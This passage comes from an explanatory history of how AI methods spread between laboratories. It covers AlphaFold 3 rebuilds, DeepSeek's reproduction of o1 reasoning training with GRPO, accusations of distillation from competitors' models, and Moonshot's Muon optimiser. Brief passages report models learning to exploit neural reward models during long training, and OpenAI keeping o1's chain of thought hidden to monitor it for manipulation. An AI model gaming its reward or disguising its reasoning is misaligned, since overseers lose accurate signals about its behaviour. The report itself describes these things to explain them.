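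### Four rebuilds of AlphaFold 3

By November a company could already use a similar model. The start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1 in September, four months after the paper and two months before DeepMind's code. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 six days after DeepMind's code, too soon to have built it from that code. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described its version, Protenix, in January 2025. OpenFold's developers still limited OpenFold3 to collaborators in September 2025 and released a public preview the next month.

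The last two columns give success rates for placing small molecules and for fitting antibodies to their targets. Both come from FoldBench, a set of tests that outside researchers published in 2025.

| Model | Public release | Main backers | Licence for weights | Small molecules | Antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 (website) | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Non-commercial | 65% | 48% |
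| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Investors including Thrive Capital and OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | 51% | 24% |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | MIT, public grants and the drug company Genesis Therapeutics | MIT | 55% | 34% |
| Protenix | By January 2025 | ByteDance | Apache 2.0 | 51% | 34% |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 (preview) | A consortium of universities and companies | Apache 2.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

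The Apache and MIT licences both allow commercial use, though Chai Discovery at first restricted its weights to non-commercial work. Withholding the code and weights therefore gave Isomorphic only a few months in which other drug companies had nothing comparable to download, but its lead in accuracy lasted longer.

Chai Discovery had claimed to match AlphaFold 3, scoring 77% on PoseBusters against AlphaFold 3's 76%. One percentage point on that test is about four structures, which could easily be chance. On FoldBench, which concentrates on newer structures that differ from the training data, AlphaFold 3 was well ahead of all three rebuilds tested. The OpenFold team said that its preview did not yet match AlphaFold 3 in every category. The four rebuilds therefore support the claim that organisations can build a useful system of the same kind from a public description, but not the claim that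 they can equal the original.

Boltz-1's developers trained it on about 8.7 million examples (68,000 steps of 128 each). They say AlphaFold 3 was trained on about 38 million (nearly 150,000 steps of 256 each) and used roughly four times as much computing time. This difference may explain part of the gap, but nobody has isolated the cause. In early 2026 ByteDance said that a new version of Protenix outperformed AlphaFold 3 when trained on structures from the same period. If that is right, an open model took about 21 months to catch up.

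AlphaFold 2's openness also helped with these rebuilds. Diffusion models tend to generate neat structures for parts of a protein that are actually floppy. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this error by adding an older AlphaFold model's predictions, in which such parts appear as long loops, to the training data. Anyone could do the same, because DeepMind had already published that model's weights.

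### Why proteins are easier than language

A team rebuilding AlphaFold can get nearly all of the data for free. Journals generally require experimenters to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before a paper is published, so DeepMind trained its models on data that others had to share. The sequence databases are public as well. When Jumper and colleagues left out two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, AlphaFold 2's average score at the contest fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Leaving out either one alone lowered it by less than a point. One of the two was made for the project, but several competing teams also used it because it was public. Developers of large language models, by contrast, seldom publish their training text.

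The training runs are also much smaller. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights. One training run used 128 cores of Google's third-generation AI chips for about 11 days. Each of those chips has two cores and can perform at most 123 trillion operations a second, so the run took no more than

64 × 123 trillion × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute. The true figure is lower because chips never run at full speed. But DeepMind also trained several models and must have run many experiments, which added to the total. A university group can raise money for a project of this size, as the OpenFold and MIT teams did.

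People who rebuild AlphaFold can also measure how well their versions work, because experiments keep producing new structures to test them against, whereas people disagree about what makes a chatbot's answer good. Many academics also already knew the field, because universities had been entering CASP since 1994.

### Isomorphic Labs keeps its new system private

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the company claimed substantial improvements over AlphaFold 3 on four tasks: placing a drug molecule on a protein, fitting antibodies to their targets, estimating how strongly a molecule binds, and finding places on a protein where a drug could attach. The company said IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a test using proteins and molecules unlike those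 in the training data.

Isomorphic Labs released no code or weights, and scientists building open alternatives had to guess how to achieve similar results, according to Scientific American. The company described its announcement as a preview of only "a subset of IsoDDE's capabilities". In May Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it had raised $2.1 billion, partly to develop the system further. Thrive Capital, which had also backed Chai Discovery, led the investment.

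It isn't clear whether anyone has matched IsoDDE. A competitor can run its own model on the public tests in the report and compare scores, but only Isomorphic can run IsoDDE on new tests. Open models could already do some of what IsoDDE does. Boltz-2, which MIT and the drug company Recursion released in June 2025 under a licence allowing commercial use, estimates how strongly a molecule binds. Its developers said it approached the accuracy of much slower physics simulations.

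Isomorphic may be able to keep its method secret longer than a chatbot company could. Anyone can question a chatbot and study or train on the answers, and the AlphaFold 3 website gave scientists a limited view of what that model could do. Isomorphic uses IsoDDE every day in its own drug research, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. If it sells only the resulting drugs, competitors will see the molecules but not the predictions that led to them, though they could still hire its staff.

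## 2024–2026: reasoning models, a withheld method and its rebuilding

OpenAI sold its o1 model to the public, so it could not keep the model out of public view as Isomorphic Labs does with IsoDDE. On 12 September 2024 it released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT. Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of thought, in which it corrects mistakes and tries other approaches. OpenAI published o1's test scores and the general idea but withheld the method. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method that gave similar results on many tests and released the weights of the model it had trained.

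DeepSeek may have worked out the method from public research and OpenAI's hints, in which case public research helped reveal what OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which would mean that DeepSeek got some of the capability from the product itself.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to think about each question. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

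OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the answers. Its charts showed accuracy rising with the logarithm of compute but left out the amounts of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. It gave safety as one reason. It wanted to monitor the chain for signs of manipulation, so it could not train the chain to look acceptable, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered text. It also listed "competitive advantage", since a competitor could train its own model to imitate the raw chains.

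Outsiders could still reconstruct much of the method from a few sentences in the announcement, a point that *o1 A Technical Primer* credits to Rush, who had written *The Annotated Transformer*. In the primer's reading, o1 had no separate search program and had learned to search for a solution within its own text. This suggested that developers trying to reproduce o1 did not need to build such a program. DeepSeek's researchers later reported trying tree search, and reward models that score each step, without success.

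OpenAI may have had an early version of the method long before the announcement. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had written to the board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems, and later reports linked Q* to o1. If that link is right, OpenAI kept the method secret for at least 14 months before DeepSeek's paper. But for most of that time, competitors had little evidence that there was a method to copy.

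### The research already in public

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick, which people had used since 2022. Three papers had gone further than prompting.

In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Their model, with 6 billion weights, did about as well on common-sense questions as one 30 times larger.

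OpenAI published the second paper itself. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model to judge each step of a maths solution and another to judge only the final answer. The step-by-step model was better at picking a correct solution from a large set, and did so for 78% of the problems in a sample from MATH, a collection of contest problems. OpenAI also released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

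DeepSeek's own *DeepSeekMath*, by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, followed in February 2024. It introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler alternative to the PPO algorithm used to train InstructGPT. GRPO raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

None of these papers showed a model learning to write thousands of words of self-correcting reasoning. Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that this was possible and worth a lot of compute. DeepSeek already had an algorithm, so it may have needed little more than that knowledge.

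### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict the next token. V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. The researchers told the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and gave it no examples of good reasoning.

A program then scored the answers by fixed rules. It checked the final answers to maths problems against the known ones, and ran code against test cases. It gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The team did not use a neural reward model for reasoning, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes during long training.

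GRPO works out how good an answer is by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same question. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore counts for more. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

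The program adjusts the weights to maximise the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ.

Here ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives to the answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρᵢ within the stated limits, so the program gains nothing by making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round. The last term is a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model, much like InstructGPT's. If qᵢ is the earlier copy's probability for the answer divided by the current model's, then

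Dᵢ = qᵢ − log qᵢ − 1,

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The researchers set β to only 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

PPO usually estimates advantages with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO doesn't need one, which saves memory and computation. When Guo and colleagues tested both on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but performed nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO, like DPO, therefore made reinforcement learning easier for groups without much experience of PPO.

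Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions, with a group of 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, the model learned from about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. The researchers used R1-Zero to help make a more polished model, R1, in four stages.

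1. They collected thousands of examples of clear reasoning, drawing on R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a more natural style. They trained V3-Base to imitate these.
2. They ran GRPO on the reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This made the model slightly less accurate but easier to read.
3. They had the new model write several solutions to each problem and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole collection.
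4. They ran reinforcement learning for another 1,700 steps on both reasoning and general requests. They used neural reward models to judge helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit them.

### R1 compared with o1

The table shows some of DeepSeek's results. The o1 figures are for the version of December 2024.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
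|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (contest maths) | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

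R1 matched o1 in maths and came close in programming contests. The difference of 0.6 percentage points on AIME 2024 is meaningless, since it amounts to about a fifth of one of the contest's 30 problems. R1 was clearly worse at recalling facts, which reinforcement learning on maths and code would not have taught it.

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using the model from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. But on 24 January 2025, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on people's votes between anonymous answers. DeepSeek had therefore rebuilt the main capability. It is unknown whether DeepSeek used the same method as OpenAI, because OpenAI has never published its own.

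### What the $294,000 covers

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. According to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, it included DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's training cost, which had not appeared in the January version. The $294,000 is the price of renting Nvidia H800 chips for 147,000 hours at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the training examples took 5,000.

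The $294,000 leaves out trial runs on a model with 30 billion weights, salaries, and the work of the people who checked and rewrote examples. It also leaves out the training of V3-Base, which cost much more. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million at the same hourly rate, excluding earlier research and experiments. The $294,000 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of building R1 from nothing, but it shows that a company with a model as good as V3 could add reasoning for about 5% of what that model had cost to train.

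Reviewers also got more detail from DeepSeek than competitors usually get from a technical report. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models, which AI companies rarely do. But DeepSeek released only R1's weights, not its training data or training code.

### Kimi k1.5 and independent rediscovery

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a technical report on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same week as DeepSeek's preprint. Moonshot reported scores of 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500. Like DeepSeek, it had used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without tree search or a second network to estimate advantages. Its algorithm differed from GRPO, but also subtracted the average reward for a group of answers to the same question from each answer's reward.

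Neither company could have built its model from the other's paper in the time available. R1 and Kimi k1.5 are therefore good evidence that the two Chinese companies rediscovered the method independently of each other, unless staff had shared it privately. They are weaker evidence that the companies worked independently of OpenAI, because both had seen o1 and knew what to look for, like the second inventor in Arrow's metal example.

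DeepSeek released a public preview of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba released its reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, about a week later. The companies could hardly have made this much progress so quickly unless they already had much of the method, the staff and the base models.

### Rebuilding R1

Universities and open projects soon tested DeepSeek's description. Most used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, because training a model like V3 was far beyond their budgets. At Berkeley, Jiayi Pan and colleagues taught a small model a number puzzle in TinyZero, and Michael Luo and colleagues taught an even smaller model a slightly wider range of maths skills in DeepScaleR. Zichen Liu and colleagues in Singapore built Oat-Zero, and Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built DAPO.

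| Project | Starting model | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, January 2025 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Under $30 | Learned to check and revise its attempts at the puzzle |
| DeepScaleR, February 2025 | A 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers | About $4,500 | AIME score rose from 28.8% to 43.1% |
| Oat-Zero, March 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 27 hours on 8 A100 chips, or about $430 at $2 per chip-hour | 43.3% on AIME |
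| DAPO, March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | No price published | 50% on AIME |

None of these groups rebuilt R1 at full size, but they showed that people outside DeepSeek could get large gains from reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, at prices a university could afford. DeepScaleR is the weakest evidence for this because its starting model had already been trained on R1's outputs.

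DAPO is the most revealing, because DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to the same Qwen model and scored 47%. Yu and colleagues reached only 30% when they first ran basic GRPO, and suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. They got to 50% after making several changes, which they published with their code and data. These included skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which produce no advantage, and raising the upper clipping limit.

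DeepSeek's January preprint did not give the clipping limit, ε. In the later version, Guo and colleagues disclosed that they had set it to 10 when training R1, far above the usual 0.2 or so, and that this setting was crucial. Collins's laser builders had also faced missing details, but the AI researchers found substitutes within two months, without visiting DeepSeek, because they could run many experiments and measure the results immediately.

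### How much the base model contributed

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, so the starting model matters. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base already wrote the kind of reflective phrases that DeepSeek had presented as emerging in training. They also traced some of the growth in answer length to GRPO's penalty for wrong answers, which is smaller per token when the answer is longer.

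In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Some of the gains in Qwen-based rebuilds therefore probably came from behaviour the models had already learned, and results from Qwen alone are weak evidence that the method works in general.

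Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. They found that trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but that the original models solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts. Training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Nvidia researchers disputed this in *ProRL*, reporting that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve problems that the original version never solved.

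Guo and colleagues write that base models such as V3-Base have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out. They also say V3-Base's pretraining data included many worked solutions. If other companies' models had written some of those solutions, distillation could have contributed to R1 before reinforcement learning began.

### How distillation works

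Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief by an industry group, describes distillation as a cheap and efficient way to pass abilities from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the technique in 2015. In its original form, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's, the loss at each position is

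−Σ q(token) log p(token),

summed over every possible token. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08. Ordinary training would tell the student only that "Canberra" comes next. The teacher's probabilities also tell it that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "banana".

A competitor using an API usually cannot see all these probabilities, but it can still collect the teacher's written answers and train on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This works much better if the answers include the reasoning.

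DeepSeek showed how effective this is by distilling R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 72.6% on AIME this way, compared with 47.0% from reinforcement learning alone. For s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford trained a Qwen model of the same size on only 1,000 solutions from a Google model that displayed its reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 scored higher than o1-preview on AIME.

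Many developers legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

### Did DeepSeek distil OpenAI's models?

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Microsoft helped it investigate. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their outputs. OpenAI has not published the records behind these claims.

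In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, DeepSeek's Guo and colleagues say they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They deny intentionally adding such text in the final phase of pretraining. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek reveals secrets of low-cost AI model* states that R1 was not trained on other models' output, which goes further than DeepSeek's account.

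Several facts count against distillation as the main source of R1's reasoning. Guo and colleagues put V3-Base's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning even after the release. R1-Zero improved most during reinforcement learning, when it learned from its own answers. DeepSeek also applied the method to an Alibaba maths model that predated o1, and reported that the trained model beat GPT-4o on AIME. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other groups' rebuilds showed that DeepSeek had not needed them.

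The rebuilds are stronger evidence than the first two of these facts because they do not depend on DeepSeek's description of its own data. They show that the published method can produce large gains in reasoning, but they do not rule out that DeepSeek used something else as well. Text from OpenAI's earlier models could also have improved V3-Base, and therefore R1, without giving DeepSeek the method behind o1.

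### The accusations of 2026

The later accusations involve much more data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account data and other technical evidence, partly confirmed by other firms. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

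Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Claude's grades could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. If this is accurate, DeepSeek was using distillation alongside its published method. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so it is unclear whether the campaign contributed to R1.

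The exchanges Anthropic reported are too few to replace pretraining, but far more than a developer needs to train a model to reason. The examples DeepSeek made for R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens. If every reported exchange had produced that much text, the total would be about 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. But Moonshot's alleged total is more than four times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models, and the Stanford team needed only 1,000.

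In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator objecting that K3 was already in internal tests before Fable 5 had been available long enough for that. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Days later Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

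In August outside researchers reported behaviour in Moonshot's and Z.ai's models consistent with distillation of hidden reasoning. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that they had no proof. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users to extract hidden reasoning, and it linked a core group of those users to Moonshot. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation.

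The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip sales to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise treats distillation as a national security threat and says export controls have left China short of computing power. The companies may still be describing their records accurately, but only they and the people they have shown the records to can check.

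### Can developers prevent it?

Anthropic says it now uses software to detect suspicious patterns of questions, checks some customers more strictly, and shares technical evidence with other companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are cooperating against distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

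A developer cannot block every suspicious user without losing genuine customers. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) made this point in Senate testimony in April, saying that companies had had mixed success and had to balance preventing misuse against keeping access easy. Anthropic later said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, though it can count only the activity it detects. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, unnamed sources said the restrictions had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, one company's safeguards protect its own models but do little to slow its competitors unless other companies adopt them too.

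### What would settle the question

Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that one was distilled from the other, because both may have learned from the same web pages, including pages full of chatbot answers. Such pages could also lead a Chinese model to call itself ChatGPT or Claude, even if its developer never collected answers from those models.

A company cannot distill a model it has no way to use, so dated copies of K3 from before and after Fable's release would show whether K3's abilities improved when Fable became available. Moonshot could give the copies to an independent examiner without publishing them.

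Account records and training data would be stronger evidence together than separately. Records can show that a company collected a teacher model's answers, but not that it trained on them. An examiner with both could look for those answers in the training data. The developer could then train two smaller models, one with the answers and one without, and compare them to measure how much the answers contributed.

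Researchers could test the other explanation by training a base model only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the web contained far less chatbot writing, and then applying R1's published method. If the model improved as much as others of its size, distillation would not be necessary for the gain. A much smaller improvement would suggest that model-written text in the other models' training data had mattered, provided the base models were otherwise equally good.

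The new safeguards may also provide some evidence. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation and American companies really have cut it by 90% or more, the Chinese laboratories' next models should improve more slowly. If they keep up the same pace, either the laboratories need the teacher models less than their accusers claim or they have found another way to reach them. Unnamed sources have told The Information that the newest DeepSeek and Moonshot models relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, which would mean those laboratories had found another way, but nobody has published records that would confirm it.

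## 2018–2026: published designs adopted by competing laboratories

Outsiders can trace the adoption of a published design more easily than training on a competitor's answers, which they can rarely detect because the evidence is in private records. A company that adopts a published design often names its source and explains what it changed, as Moonshot did with the Muon optimiser and Z.ai did with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each design was in another developer's large model within eight months of publication. A third design, which runs the same layers of a network several times, dates from 2018 and was reportedly used by OpenAI in GPT-6 Astra.

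### How Muon works

An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to turn the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. Most developers of large language models have used AdamW, a close relative of the optimiser Google chose for the first transformer. AdamW sets the size of the change for each weight separately. In December 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan published a blog post about Muon, an alternative he had developed with several collaborators that autumn. Muon applies to the weights in a network's hidden layers, which form tables, or matrices, and treats each matrix as a whole.

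At every step the program calculates

M ← μM + ∇L(W)

W ← W − ηO, where M = UΣVᵀ and O = UVᵀ.

W is a matrix of weights, ∇L(W) is the matrix of slopes, and η is the learning rate. M is a running total of recent slopes, in which older ones gradually fade because μ is 0.95. The singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, splits the planned change into separate directions, and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon leaves Σ out, so every direction gets the same strength. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster way to do this, calls this step the key innovation in an optimiser that otherwise resembles ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

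Jordan had noticed that a few directions usually dominate the changes other optimisers make. He speculated that the weak directions still matter for learning.

Calculating the decomposition exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it. The program divides M by its overall size, calls the result X, and repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round changes a strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions alone. Suppose M has two directions, with strengths 3 and 0.1. After the division they are about 1.00 and 0.03, and they then change as follows.

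| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.13 |

The strengths do not settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that errors of this size did no harm. The five rounds add less than 1% to the computation in a typical training run.

The main evidence for Muon came from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Muon set a new record in October 2024 with a 35% gain in speed, and the next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used it. Jordan trusted this evidence more than a typical research paper. Papers often compare a new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW, but anyone in the contest who could beat Muon by tuning AdamW better could have taken the record back. He did not know whether Muon would work for models with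 more than 20 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. He later joined OpenAI.

### Moonshot scales it up

Moonshot had answered much of that question by February 2025. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, cite Jordan's post in their first sentence and list the problems he had left open. When they trained larger models on more text, Muon's advantage shrank, and some weights grew so large that the chips' 16-bit number format could no longer represent them precisely. They therefore changed the update to

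W ← W − η(0.2√max(A, B) O + λW).

The term λW shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as AdamW already did. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry of O has size 1/√max(A, B), so without a correction, large matrices change too slowly and small ones too quickly. In a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, for example, the typical entry is 1/64. Multiplying it by 64 and then by 0.2 gives 0.2, which is about the typical size of AdamW's updates. A team can therefore keep the learning rate it tuned for AdamW and skip a compute-intensive search for a new one.

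Muon also needed new code for large clusters. With AdamW, each chip can update its own share of the weights, but Muon needs the slopes for a whole matrix at once. Liu and colleagues wrote and released a program that gathers the pieces without a noticeable delay.

Moonshot compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW on models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights and found that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. In the fitted curves, loss falls as C^−0.052 with Muon and C^−0.054 with AdamW, where C is compute, so the saving shrinks as runs grow. Moonshot's next large model used more than 8,000 times as much compute as the biggest of these test runs. If the curves still held at that scale, Muon would need about 74% of AdamW's compute. This estimate is rough because it depends on a small difference between two rounded exponents.

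The team then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. After 1.2 trillion tokens, they compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37% on HumanEval, the programming test, and the other model scored 29%. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, and Moonlight scored two points lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Muon was less useful to people who start from someone else's weights. When Liu and colleagues used it to train a public Qwen model a little further, it scored slightly lower on all four tests than with Adam. A model seems to do best when developers use the same optimiser throughout, and most public models had first been trained with AdamW.

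### Muon in Kimi K2

In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Bai, Bao and colleagues report in *Kimi K2* (2025) that they trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, a modified optimiser.

Moonshot needed the modification because some attention scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into attention weights, grew too large. In a trial run with a 53-billion-weight model, the largest passed 1,000, and scores that high can make the loss jump or ruin a run. One common remedy is to rescale the queries and keys before comparing them. This did not fit the attention design Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek-V3, which saves memory by never writing out the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot therefore had to find its own solution to a problem that came from combining two published methods.

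To keep attention scores from growing too large, Moonshot AI checked the largest score, S, in each of the parallel attention calculations after every training step. If S is above 100, the program multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √(100/S). For a score of 400, that halves both sets of weights, and the score falls to 100. (Some of the weights in DeepSeek's design need slightly different treatment.) The limit was active early in training, but after about 30% of the run the scores stayed below 100 without adjustment. The loss never spiked, whereas Meta's engineers had to intervene repeatedly when OPT-175B's loss shot up. Moonshot's shorter announcement, *Kimi K2*, suggests that other developers could use the technique to stabilise their own training.

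Moonshot also borrowed most of K2's architecture from DeepSeek-V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Kimi K2* describes how the two differ.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
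| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Parallel attention calculations per layer | 128 | 64 |

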